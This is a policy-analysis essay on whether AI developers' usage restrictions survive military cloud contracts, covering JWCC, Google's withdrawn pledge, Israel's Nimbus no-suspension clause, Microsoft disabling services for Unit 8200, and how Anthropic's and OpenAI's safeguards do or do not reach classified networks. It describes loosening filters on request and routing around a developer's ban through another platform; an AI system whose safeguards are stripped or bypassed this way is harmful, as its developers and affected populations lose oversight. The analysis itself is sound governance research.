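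The draft would require the largest cloud companies to provide AI at all classification levels and in places with poor or no connectivity, along with services for labelling data, training models and deploying them in operations. Much of this was already in JWCC, but the draft puts more emphasis on AI, on keeping it running in the field, and on analysis that combines data from several organisations.

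This design makes both of the best-known red lines harder to monitor. A model on a portable device in a combat zone is closer to the weapons it might direct and further from its developer. Tools that combine records across organisations are useful for logistics and intelligence, but an agency would also need them to assemble profiles of a whole population. Neither feature is itself a forbidden use, and the Pentagon has ordinary reasons to want both.

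The second tier could let independent developers negotiate usage terms without depending on a cloud company, if they can sell there under their own contracts. Whether they can will depend on the tier's rules, which the agency has not yet set out.

### How Google's restrictions changed

Google kept its pledge for more than two years after it joined JWCC. The two were compatible on paper because the pledge limited what Google itself would design or deploy AI for, while JWCC obliged it to supply general-purpose services that the Pentagon could use for its own purposes. This made the pledge narrower than a red line, since a rule against building weapons doesn't clearly forbid selling a language model to an office that helps plan air strikes.

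On 4 February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles and removed the list of forbidden applications. In the new version, the company promised human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. The revision did not itself change any customer's contract, but it removed a public commitment that employees and outsiders could hold the company to. Google won its Pentagon AI contract five months later.

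In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose. Google reportedly described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. The two sides agreed that the system was not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But the agreement reportedly gave Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and required Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

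These reported terms are far weaker than the 2018 pledge. An AI weapon with a human supervisor would have breached the pledge but is consistent with the new agreement. The wording on surveillance is ambiguous, since "appropriate human oversight" could be read as allowing even mass surveillance if officials supervise it. A statement that the parties do not intend a use also gives Google less to enforce than a government promise not to engage in it.

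The term on filters may matter more than the wording of the limits. Trained refusals and filters can keep working on a classified network even when Google cannot see what the customer is doing, but if Google must loosen them on request, the customer controls them too. Some adjustments would be reasonable, because a filter designed for the public might block an analyst from reading about explosives or translating a terrorist's messages. The reported terms do not show how far Google must go or whether it could refuse a particular change.

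More than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. The company went ahead with the work, saying it still opposed the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

### Does infrastructure revenue explain the change?

In 2018, Google had the smallest government cloud business of the three companies and was the only one to make such a pledge. It then gained government business and dropped the pledge. Both facts support the revenue explanation, but the change within one company is better evidence than the comparison between firms.

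JWCC's size makes this less convincing. If the four suppliers split the full $9 billion ceiling equally over five years, each would receive $450 million a year, and orders need not reach that ceiling. Google's share would be about 1 per cent of its cloud business's 2024 revenue of about $43 billion. The relevant sum is larger if Google was thinking about future contracts and about other agencies that follow the Pentagon's lead, but JWCC alone was hardly enough to leave Google no choice.

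The dates don't fit especially well either. A supplier under pressure would probably make concessions before signing or at renewal, but Google signed JWCC in 2022 with its pledge intact and dropped the pledge more than two years later. It did so in 2025, shortly before the Pentagon's AI contracts, so the prospect of selling models may have mattered more than the cloud business Google already had. No public record shows an official linking JWCC orders to Google's AI Principles.

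Revenue better explains why Google bid for JWCC at all. In 2021 its cloud division was still losing money and trailed Amazon and Microsoft, and government work offered a way to grow. But at that point Google changed what it was willing to sell without changing its published restrictions.

Competition between AI developers is a better-supported explanation, because companies with no government cloud business were moving in the same direction. OpenAI had removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November. Neither was protecting a cloud contract with the Pentagon. By early 2025 Google's pledge was therefore an exception among leading developers, and keeping it would have left military work to rivals without preventing it. Google also gave competition as its reason, although its blog post described competition between democracies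 and their adversaries and did not dwell on sales.

Politics probably played some part. Google revised its principles two weeks after President Trump returned to office, and his administration wanted fewer restrictions on AI. Google was also waiting for a court to decide whether it would have to sell its Chrome browser, as the Justice Department had asked in an antitrust case. The case gave the government far more leverage over Google than a share of JWCC did. There is no direct evidence that it influenced the principles, but a large company in that position might want to please the government for reasons unrelated to its cloud contracts.

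The effect of changes inside the company is harder to judge. Kurian took over the cloud division in early 2019 and pursued government customers more actively than his predecessor, Diane Greene. But Pichai announced the pledge in 2018 and was still chief executive when Google withdrew it, so new leadership is at most a partial explanation. The decline in employees' influence is clearer. In 2018 their protests helped end Google's role in Maven. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with Israel, and in 2026 it signed the classified agreement despite the letter. If a company has less reason to keep a restriction once it no longer fears losing staff, it can drop the restriction even when the revenue at stake has not grown.

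Microsoft and Amazon provide only a limited comparison because neither had a pledge like the one Google dropped. Their larger government businesses may have discouraged them from making one. It is equally possible that their managers never objected to weapons work and would have sold to the Pentagon on the same terms with no cloud revenue at stake.

Both companies did restrict police use of their technology. In June 2020, while they were still fighting over JEDI, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to US police departments until there was a national law. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. Large infrastructure suppliers can evidently refuse a use to police departments when the $10 billion contract is with another customer. Refusing the Pentagon itself would be harder, and there is no publicly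 known case under JEDI or JWCC that tested whether they would.

Competition and politics explain Google's 2025 revision better than JWCC revenue does. But the cloud contract may have made the later steps easier, since by then Google had the certifications, the cleared staff and a duty to offer its new services at every classification level. In 2018 Google could stay out of classified AI by declining to bid, but after 2022 it would have had to ask the Pentagon for an exception.

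## What did Google and Amazon give up in Israel's Nimbus contract, and what could Microsoft still do?

JWCC's work statement leaves it unclear whether a supplier may cut off a military user who breaks its rules. Israel's Nimbus contract reportedly bars Google and Amazon from suspending service to any part of the government. Microsoft supplied Israel's defence ministry under separate contracts without such a clause. In September 2025 it disabled cloud and AI services for an intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls in bulk on Microsoft's servers. The Israeli government got different outcomes under the two arrangements, but the companies also differed in other ways.

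### A cloud for the whole government

Nimbus is Israel's programme for moving its ministries, public authorities and armed forces onto commercial cloud platforms. In April 2021 the Finance Ministry chose Amazon Web Services and Google over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM for the $1.2 billion project, according to *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners* (Orbach, 2021). The contract runs for an initial seven years. NDTV reported that the winners also had to build data centres in Israel, with an initial investment of 4 billion shekels, to keep government data in the country. Amazon opened three of them about two years later, according to Globes' *AWS launches Israel cloud region, to invest $7.2b*.

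The package includes AI, and the defence ministry and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, are among its users. Both use Nimbus for unclassified work, according to internal Google reports that journalists obtained for The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). A separate contract, code-named Natrolite, was to cover classified work. Google did not answer questions about whether it takes part in Natrolite.

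A published appendix to the tender lists companies and public bodies that must buy any cloud services they need through Nimbus, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon*. The list includes the Bank of Israel, two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), and IAI's subsidiary Elta. Rafael makes the Spike missile, and IAI makes the Heron drone that often carries it. Nobody on the list has to use the cloud at all, and an office that prefers another supplier can ask two government committees for an exemption. The appendix doesn't detail what the arms makers buy, though Rafael has announced that it was moving some unclassified systems to Amazon.

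This duty locks public bodies into using Google and Amazon before those bodies have moved any data or trained any staff. It therefore gives Israel a strong reason to make sure that neither supplier can leave.

The contract's price understates what the suppliers stood to gain. If Google and Amazon split the $1.2 billion equally, each would receive about $86 million a year. Google internally forecast $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, or roughly $660 million a year, because it expected an Israeli data centre to attract banks and large companies as well as the army. Boaz Maoz, who ran Google's cloud business in Israel, said in an interview with Orbach (2021), *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done*, that the win was a strategic target for the whole company.

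### The reported terms

Israel has published some of the tender papers but keeps the contract confidential, so the public knows several of the most important terms only from leaks.

The published documents show that the suppliers' standard terms of service don't apply. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* quotes a 63-page overview from the government's procurement website, under which "Adjusted Terms of Service" replace them entirely. The Finance Ministry declined to release the adjusted terms, so outsiders can't tell how far they depart from the standard ones. But the overview allows the government to use any service in a supplier's catalogue in any way.

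Nimbus also has a digital marketplace where officials can get other companies' software through the two clouds. Another contract document that The Intercept reviewed bars any restrictions on services there, expressly including "permitted use" rules. If an independent developer sold a model through this marketplace, its usage policy would presumably not bind the Israeli user.

Leaked Israeli documents describe the permitted uses more exactly. The Guardian obtained a finalised version of the contract and internal Finance Ministry papers, which it investigated with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call (The Wire republished the account). According to a ministry analysis, the government may use any service as it likes, provided it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The copyright and resale limits protect the suppliers' business, and the other limit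 only requires the government to follow its own country's law. This is in substance an "any lawful use" term, agreed almost five years before the Pentagon began demanding one from every AI vendor. If a surveillance programme was legal in Israel, a supplier would have no contractual ground to object to it.

Within weeks of the award, Zviel Ganz of the Finance Ministry's legal department confirmed the no-suspension clause. When journalists asked whether the companies could shut down services, Ganz replied that under the tender requirements "the answer is no", Data Center Dynamics reported. Ganz added that the companies could not refuse to serve particular government bodies either. According to the leaked papers, the ban applies even if Israel's use breaches the companies' terms of service or the companies change their policies. A supplier that cut off service anyway would face legal action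 and heavy financial penalties (P in the bargaining inequality), though nobody has published the amount. The Jerusalem Post also describes heavy sanctions for a unilateral withdrawal, along with an arbitration system for disputes.

The officials who drafted the clause worried that employees or shareholders would press a company to withdraw, that activists would sue in Europe, or that a foreign court would order services cut off. One leaked document describes the danger that suppliers might "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. This is roughly how a company comes to enforce a red line. A supplier can still have reasons to refuse a use, but the clause makes acting on them a breach of contract.

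According to Google's own papers, the company would also have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the service. A special team of Israeli employees with security clearances would receive some information from the state that they could not share with the rest of Google. If Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the interpretation most favourable to the government would prevail. In a December 2020 email, a Google lawyer, Edward du Boulay, warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable, that Israel could change it unilaterally, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue over breaches of the permitted uses.

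### What Google and Amazon say about the contract

Google has said for years that its ordinary rules apply. In 2024 its spokespeople told several publications that Nimbus serves ministries "who agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and pointed to the public versions of both documents. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, gave employees a similar assurance. When asked about the adjusted terms, another spokesperson said Google had been very clear about the rules governing Nimbus and nothing had changed. In 2021 Maoz had told Orbach that Israel had read Google's terms of service, that they did not contradict the contract, and that Google would honour every word of it.

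Google's statement about the terms of service contradicts the published overview, unless the company means the adjusted version. Its statement about the usage policy may be literally true, since one of the leaked Google reports indicates that Israel agreed to abide by that policy. But the same report treats the policy as a tool against things like illegal images and computer viruses, and rates the risk of a breach as relatively low on the grounds that a government should not be posting harmful content. The policy could therefore apply to Israel and still have no bearing on what its army does.

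Google also maintains that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Unclassified office systems for an arms maker might be consistent with that statement. But "not directed at" describes Google's intent, and the published documents let the government decide what to run.

Amazon says it respects customers' privacy, does not discuss its relationship with them without their consent, and has no visibility into their workloads. Google declined to comment on which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and neither company addressed the no-suspension clause in its reply.

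Both companies responded more firmly to another reported term. If a foreign country's court ordered them to hand over Israel's data and keep the order secret, they would reportedly alert Israel with a coded payment based on that country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google said it was false to imply that it had taken part in illegal activity, and called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Israel's Finance Ministry said any suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless. It added that its suppliers accept strict obligations that protect Israel's vital interests, and declined to discuss confidential commercial terms.

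### The advice to leave AI out

Four months before the deal, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that Israel might use the cloud to violate human rights, including in the West Bank, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. One of the consultants, Business for Social Responsibility, proposed that Google sell the cloud but withhold machine learning and AI from the military. An internal report also recommended getting extra assurances from Israel, but it is not public whether Google got them.

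Google apparently did not follow the consultant's advice, since The Intercept had reported by 2022 that its full range of AI tools was available to the defence ministry. It probably could not have done so under terms that opened the whole catalogue to every government body. Nimbus was an all-or-nothing choice, as JEDI had been, but Google accepted it after turning JEDI down.

This is the clearest evidence so far that bundling can weaken a restriction. The same internal assessment set out both the expected infrastructure revenue and the human rights risk, and the company went ahead. The timing also fits the bargaining argument, because Israel made its demands before signing, while five large companies still wanted the work. Google and Amazon beat Microsoft, reportedly in part because they were willing to accept the controls.

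Some of this is due to competition rather than bundling, since a government with five bidders can dictate terms for a stand-alone product too. But Israel would have had less reason to insist on a no-suspension clause for a product it could replace in a month, such as a translation tool. It wanted the clause because it was planning to move most of the state's data to two foreign companies.

### Microsoft cuts off an intelligence unit

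Microsoft kept working for the Israeli government after losing the tender. Most ministries were still using its services thirty months after the award, according to Globes' *Israeli ministries slow to adopt AWS, Google cloud services*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the army still relied largely on Microsoft's servers in late 2025. Microsoft's agreement with the defence ministry was a standard commercial one that incorporated the company's usage policy and its code of conduct for AI. Microsoft says its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

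In May 2025, after months of concern among employees and the public about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) reported that a first review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken those terms. Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, with help from an outside firm. It cautioned that it could not see how customers use its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

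On 6 August the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure since 2022. Sources told the journalists that the unit had concluded its own systems could not hold a whole population's calls. By July the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Berger (2025) gives these details in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (IHRB, 2026) reports that three sources from the unit said the recordings had helped to plan air strikes and justify arrests.

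#### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the investigators had used the company's own financial records, internal documents, emails and messages. He said these supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

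Billing data of this kind shows how much a customer stores but not what it stores. In Microsoft's case, the journalists' sources supplied that information. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments. Google and Amazon must also keep records of what they bill for, so they might be able to investigate a detailed press report in a similar way.

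Microsoft therefore acted without establishing what the files contained. It gave ministry officials a chance to show that their use complied with its terms, which left the customer to explain its use. Under Nimbus, if Google's internal reading is right, a dispute over the terms would start from the interpretation most favorable to Israel.

A company can have every contractual right to ask questions and still get poor answers from its own subsidiary. IHRB, an institute that studies business and human rights, attributes the first review's failure partly to Israel-based staff who did not disclose what they knew about the project. Some of them had served in Unit 8200.

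#### What it cut and what it kept supplying

Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. It kept supplying the ministry with software, professional services, other Azure services and AI such as translation, and it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. A supplier with many products has this milder option of withdrawing some services while continuing to provide others.

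The cut-off probably did little to protect the people whose calls the unit had recorded. According to Berger, Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the move and backed up its data, and that the army had lost no operational capability. Microsoft's announcement came seven weeks after the Guardian's report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions public reports of a planned transfer to a competitor but doesn't name the company. No public record confirms that the transfer took place.

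#### Developments in 2026

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left the company in May 2026. Microsoft's announcement, *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026), praised the subsidiary's growth under him, but Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work for the defence ministry. Microsoft put the Israeli office under its French one.

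Microsoft closed its inquiry in June with its findings unchanged. It promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply as circumstances change, and a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. Google accepted in writing that staff with clearances may learn things they cannot tell their employer, and the last of Microsoft's promises addresses that weakness. The Decoder pointed out that the final report leaves out the departures in Israel and that nobody had examined the contents of the military data.

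Campaigners want Microsoft to go further. On 7 December 2026, two advocacy groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of an app through which Palestinians apply for Israeli military permits, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The groups rely on internal records from a whistleblower. On the same day, a coalition of legal organisations sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining Israeli contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

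### Pressure from employees and shareholders

If a company is reluctant to enforce its own rule, its employees and shareholders may be the only people who can make it act. They can make inaction harder by resigning, protesting, leaking documents or voting against the board. Such pressure worked in 2018, when Google left Project Maven.

Employee pressure has not changed Google's position on Nimbus. More than 250 Google employees signed a letter in May 2021 asking the company to end contracts with institutions such as the Israeli army. Two months later Maoz said that employees' opinions did not affect how Google ran its business, and after the sit-ins of 2024 the company dismissed the protesters. In 2025 the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, also recommended voting against a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of whether customers' military and surveillance uses contribute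 to human rights harms, saying its existing oversight was sufficient.

Microsoft's employees also protested. In August 2025, current and former staff and other activists set up an encampment at the company's headquarters in Redmond, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). About a dozen employees lost their jobs or were arrested after protests over the war, according to an Associated Press report in The New Arab. JNS reported that shareholder groups in Europe and the United States had also pressed Microsoft about its presence in some countries, reportedly including Israel.

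Even so, press reports seem to have been the immediate cause of the cut-off. AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigns on the issue, says in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* that the journalists' revelations sparked the decision. IHRB also credits outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than internal criticism. The timing fits this account, because months of protest had produced only a review that cleared the company. But the protests helped bring about that first review, and Smith announced the cut-off in a message to staff acknowledging how many of them cared about the subject. The protests seem to have made Microsoft willing to investigate the evidence that journalists later provided.

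A no-suspension clause makes pressure from employees much less effective. Before the contract is signed, employees need only persuade managers to forgo a sale, but afterwards they are asking the company to break the contract and pay the penalty. Managers can then truthfully say that the contract forbids them to suspend service. Employees can still leak what they know, which may embarrass the customer or prompt a regulator to act.

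### Testing the contrast

Several things differed between the two sides besides the contract.

| | Google and Amazon under Nimbus | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Confidential adjusted terms | Standard commercial terms |
| Right to stop a forbidden use | None, reportedly, with penalties for trying | Yes |
| Location of the data | Mainly Israel | The Netherlands, for the disputed archive |
| Detailed press reports of a forbidden use | No equivalent about Nimbus | Yes, partly supported by Microsoft's own records |
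| Employee protest | Yes | Yes |
| Result | No publicly known suspension | Some services disabled for one unit |

Employee protest is the weakest of the rival explanations, since employees protested at both Microsoft and Google, and Google's began earlier. Press exposure is a much stronger explanation. Most of the extensive critical coverage of Nimbus has been about its terms and customers, and Google and Amazon have not had to answer a report as specific as the one about Unit 8200. The closest was an April 2024 account in +972 Magazine of the Israeli army using facial recognition in Google Photos to identify Palestinians in Gaza. Google would not say whether it allowed this, and it is unclear whether that use involved Nimbus. Without a comparable exposure, nobody can know whether Google or Amazon would have acted if they had been free to.

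European law may have mattered as much as press coverage. The disputed archive was in the Netherlands, where strict data protection rules apply, and IHRB reports that this legal risk alarmed Microsoft. Israel designed Nimbus to keep data in the country, partly in anticipation of such cases. Bundling is still relevant to this explanation, because the location of a data centre is part of an infrastructure deal. This suggests that a bundle with local data centres can protect a government from foreign regulators as well as from the supplier.

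The size of Microsoft's Israeli defence business is hard to assess because the company has not published its value. The Guardian put Microsoft's engineering support for intelligence units during the war at about $10 million, which is small compared with Nimbus, but that figure excludes cloud and software sales. Microsoft had most of the ministries and much of the army as customers, and it risked that business to enforce a rule, so a large infrastructure relationship does not always stop a supplier from acting on its restrictions.

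The contracts may instead reflect the companies' values, with Google and Amazon accepting terms that Microsoft refused because it was more concerned about surveillance. The evidence for this is mixed. Microsoft bid for Nimbus and, according to Orbach, went to court to try to delay the announcement of the result. It evidently wanted the contract, but we don't know how many of Israel's terms it would have accepted.

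So the comparison can't show that the no-suspension clause caused Google and Amazon to stay passive. It does show that Microsoft could disable services for one military unit while keeping most of its business with the ministry. Under the reported terms of Nimbus, Google or Amazon would have breached the contract by doing the same. Microsoft was also selling a bundle of cloud storage, AI, software and engineering help, so bundling alone didn't prevent enforcement. Enforcement depended on whether the government had used the bundled deal as an opportunity to take away the supplier's right to stop service.

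If the unit did move its archive to Amazon, that would be a far better test, because the customer, recordings and purpose would be the same but the contract would be different. Amazon's published policy also forbids using its cloud to violate people's legal rights. But Amazon says it can't see its customers' workloads, and under Nimbus it reportedly couldn't act even if it saw a violation.

Microsoft's refusal has lost it a modest amount of business so far. In May 2026 JNS reported that the defence ministry was expected to seek renewal of its main Microsoft contracts later in the year, probably on a smaller scale. Defence units had already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to a daily.dev summary of the Globes report. Some of that business would have left Microsoft anyway, since Nimbus was meant to take it over. Berger warns that if companies often cut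 off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. It would be easier for Israel to ask Microsoft, at the renewal, for the terms that Google and Amazon accepted in 2021.

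## Whose rules apply when a model reaches the government through another company's platform?

When Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, it was enforcing its own rules on its own servers. A developer whose model reaches a government through another company's platform has to rely on that company to pass on the developer's rules, and often to notice when someone breaks them. In 2023 the Pentagon reportedly tried OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI's policy still banned military use. Anthropic's red lines did reach the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

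### How a restriction gets lost between contracts

At least two contracts stand between the developer and the official who uses the model. The developer has one with the platform company, which may be a cloud provider or an integrator, and the platform company has another with the government. If an integrator runs its software on another company's cloud, there is a third. For a restriction to reach the government, the developer must require each company to repeat it in the next contract, and the government must accept it in the last.

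Even if the contract with the government includes the developer's restriction, the developer may have little power to enforce it. A contract generally gives rights only to the parties that signed it, so the platform company would have to enforce the restriction against its own customer. In US procurement, a subcontractor generally can't bring a claim against the government itself and needs the prime contractor, which holds the government contract, to do so. Klyman cites a similar criticism of the licences for openly released models, which is that a company that takes a model under such a licence need not enforce the restrictions against the next user, and the developer can't sue that user.

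A direct agreement with the government only partly solves this problem. As Tillipman points out, when the military uses a model inside an integrator's product, the terms that apply may be in a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer, with different rights and remedies. These agreements are rarely public. Klyman found that developers' contracts with cloud providers often include use restrictions, but could not determine how much they differ from the developers' published policies.

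Platform companies also have little reason to defend a particular developer's rule, because an agency that switches to another model on the same platform is still their customer. On its public-sector blog, AWS (Amazon Web Services) advises customers to start by identifying models whose policies permit their intended use, and to test which requests the models refuse. This advice may keep some agencies from breaking a policy by accident, but an agency that wants to use a model in a way its developer forbids can also follow it to find a more permissive model.

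### OpenAI's ban and Microsoft's terms

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. In March 2026, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had nevertheless been experimenting in 2023 with Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and said that Microsoft's own terms of service applied to it. The spokesperson did not say exactly when the Pentagon got access, but noted that the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025.

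Microsoft's statement suggests how the Pentagon could have used the models without breaking any contract. If Azure customers agreed only to Microsoft's terms, the Pentagon never accepted OpenAI's ban. But Microsoft's terms could have included some of OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft could have required Microsoft to pass them on. It is also unclear whether OpenAI knew about the experiments, or whether they involved more than tasks like summarising purchasing rules, which are military use only in a loose sense.

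If the Pentagon had gone to OpenAI directly in 2023, it would have had to accept the ban or ask OpenAI to decide on an exception. Going through Azure apparently made that decision unnecessary. If the report is right, a platform made a restriction ineffective without anyone threatening OpenAI or persuading it to change its policy. The episode is weaker evidence about red lines, because OpenAI dropped the ban soon afterwards and might have dropped it earlier if the Pentagon had asked directly.

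After the ban ended, OpenAI's models reached the armed forces openly by a similar route. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir partnered to offer AI services centred on GPT-4 to US defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). Fortune also noted that government records may obscure OpenAI's work because they list its partners as the primary contractors. Outsiders may therefore struggle to find out that an agency is using a model, let alone whose rules apply.

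### Claude on classified networks

According to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Anthropic partnered with Palantir in late 2024 to bring Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most reliable account of how this worked. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court ruled largely for Anthropic in August, but a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

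In this case the restrictions applied to at least the companies whose platforms the Pentagon used. Those companies had agreed to a special usage policy, looser than Anthropic's commercial one. As of January 2026 the special policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

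It is less clear whether the Pentagon itself had promised to respect those limits. In the memorandum that justified the designation, Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use that was "clearly permitted" under its contract with "our Prime contractor". So the terms he cited were in a contract between two companies. Michael evidently treated them as relevant to what the military could do, but the court did not say whether the prime contractor's own agreement with the Pentagon repeated them.

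#### What Anthropic could see and do

The court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's role in deployment ended once it supplied the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. After that, it could not access, alter or shut down the model, or see users' prompts. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring tool could not intervene. The commercial version's safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

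Anthropic could not update a deployed model like ordinary software; it had to train a replacement. Before each new model went into use, cloud providers and the Pentagon tested it with prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. If it had found that users could easily talk a deployed model out of its refusals, it could only have offered a replacement, and the Pentagon would have decided whether and when to install it.

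These facts come mainly from declarations by two Anthropic executives, and they helped the company's case because the Pentagon had justified the designation partly by arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic also told the appeals court in April that it had no visibility or "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). But the Pentagon controls the networks and had a strong incentive to produce evidence of a hidden connection. It produced none and backed away from the claim, so the executives' account is probably accurate.

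#### How Anthropic might have learned of a breach

Without access to prompts or risk scores, Anthropic depended on other people to tell it about a forbidden use. According to a declaration by Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a red line. If they did propose this, the procedure would have worked only when officials chose to call, and an official who expected a refusal or thought the red line didn't apply could have used the model without calling.

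The other possible source was the integrator. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor that supports military operations, had questioned Claude's use in one of them. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's reliability, the ethics of the operation or something else. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it did not object to the use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. The Pentagon still cited the comment as a reason to distrust the company.

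After that reaction, integrators are unlikely to tell developers much. Integrators depend on the Pentagon for business and may not be allowed to discuss an operation. A developer that asks them also risks its own relationship with the Pentagon.

### When the platform company does the monitoring

Secrecy explains much of Anthropic's lack of access on classified networks, but a developer can also be unable to see how customers use its model on an ordinary commercial cloud. Amazon sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that developers cannot enter the accounts in which their models run, and AWS's *Data retention* says that Amazon does not share customers' prompts or the models' answers with the developers.

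An earlier version of the AWS page describes a setting that let Amazon share customers' data with developers, which certain models required. Amazon has kept the setting for compatibility but no longer shares anything through it. Instead, some developers require customers to accept review by Amazon's staff before using their models. For Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, customers must let Amazon store their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and review them. Bedrock blocks requests from customers who have not accepted this.

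The software in effect passes the condition on to each customer, so Amazon doesn't have to negotiate it separately and customers can't overlook it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may also use automated checks for breaches of its own and developers' policies, ask a customer to explain its use, and suspend access if the customer doesn't comply or answer. This is more than Klyman found in 2024, when there was little evidence that platform companies enforced developers' policies.

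But a developer that uses this arrangement relies on Amazon's judgement. Amazon decides which flagged conversations deserve attention and whether to suspend a customer that may also buy its storage and computing power. Some eligible customers can avoid the storage requirement. These rules cover Amazon's commercial service, and its classified regions may follow different ones.

### Can a developer keep its safeguards running inside a classified cloud?

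When OpenAI announced its classified agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, it criticised other developers for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own "safety stack", including its classifiers, so it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see and block forbidden uses on networks where Anthropic could do neither.

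OpenAI attributes much of this to its decision to offer the models only through the cloud. That means the models run in a data centre rather than on a drone or a soldier's laptop, but a classified cloud can also be air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks. In that case, OpenAI's staff in San Francisco couldn't watch its users any more than Anthropic's could. The classifiers could still run inside the network, but someone with a clearance would have to read the alerts and bring in updates.

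So the important difference from Anthropic's arrangement is the right to run monitoring software and have cleared employees inside the network. Running the model in the cloud makes this easier but doesn't guarantee it. The cleared employees might be unable to tell the rest of the company what they had seen, as with Google's special team in Israel. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how their warning would reach an executive with the authority to stop a use.

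#### The critics' reply

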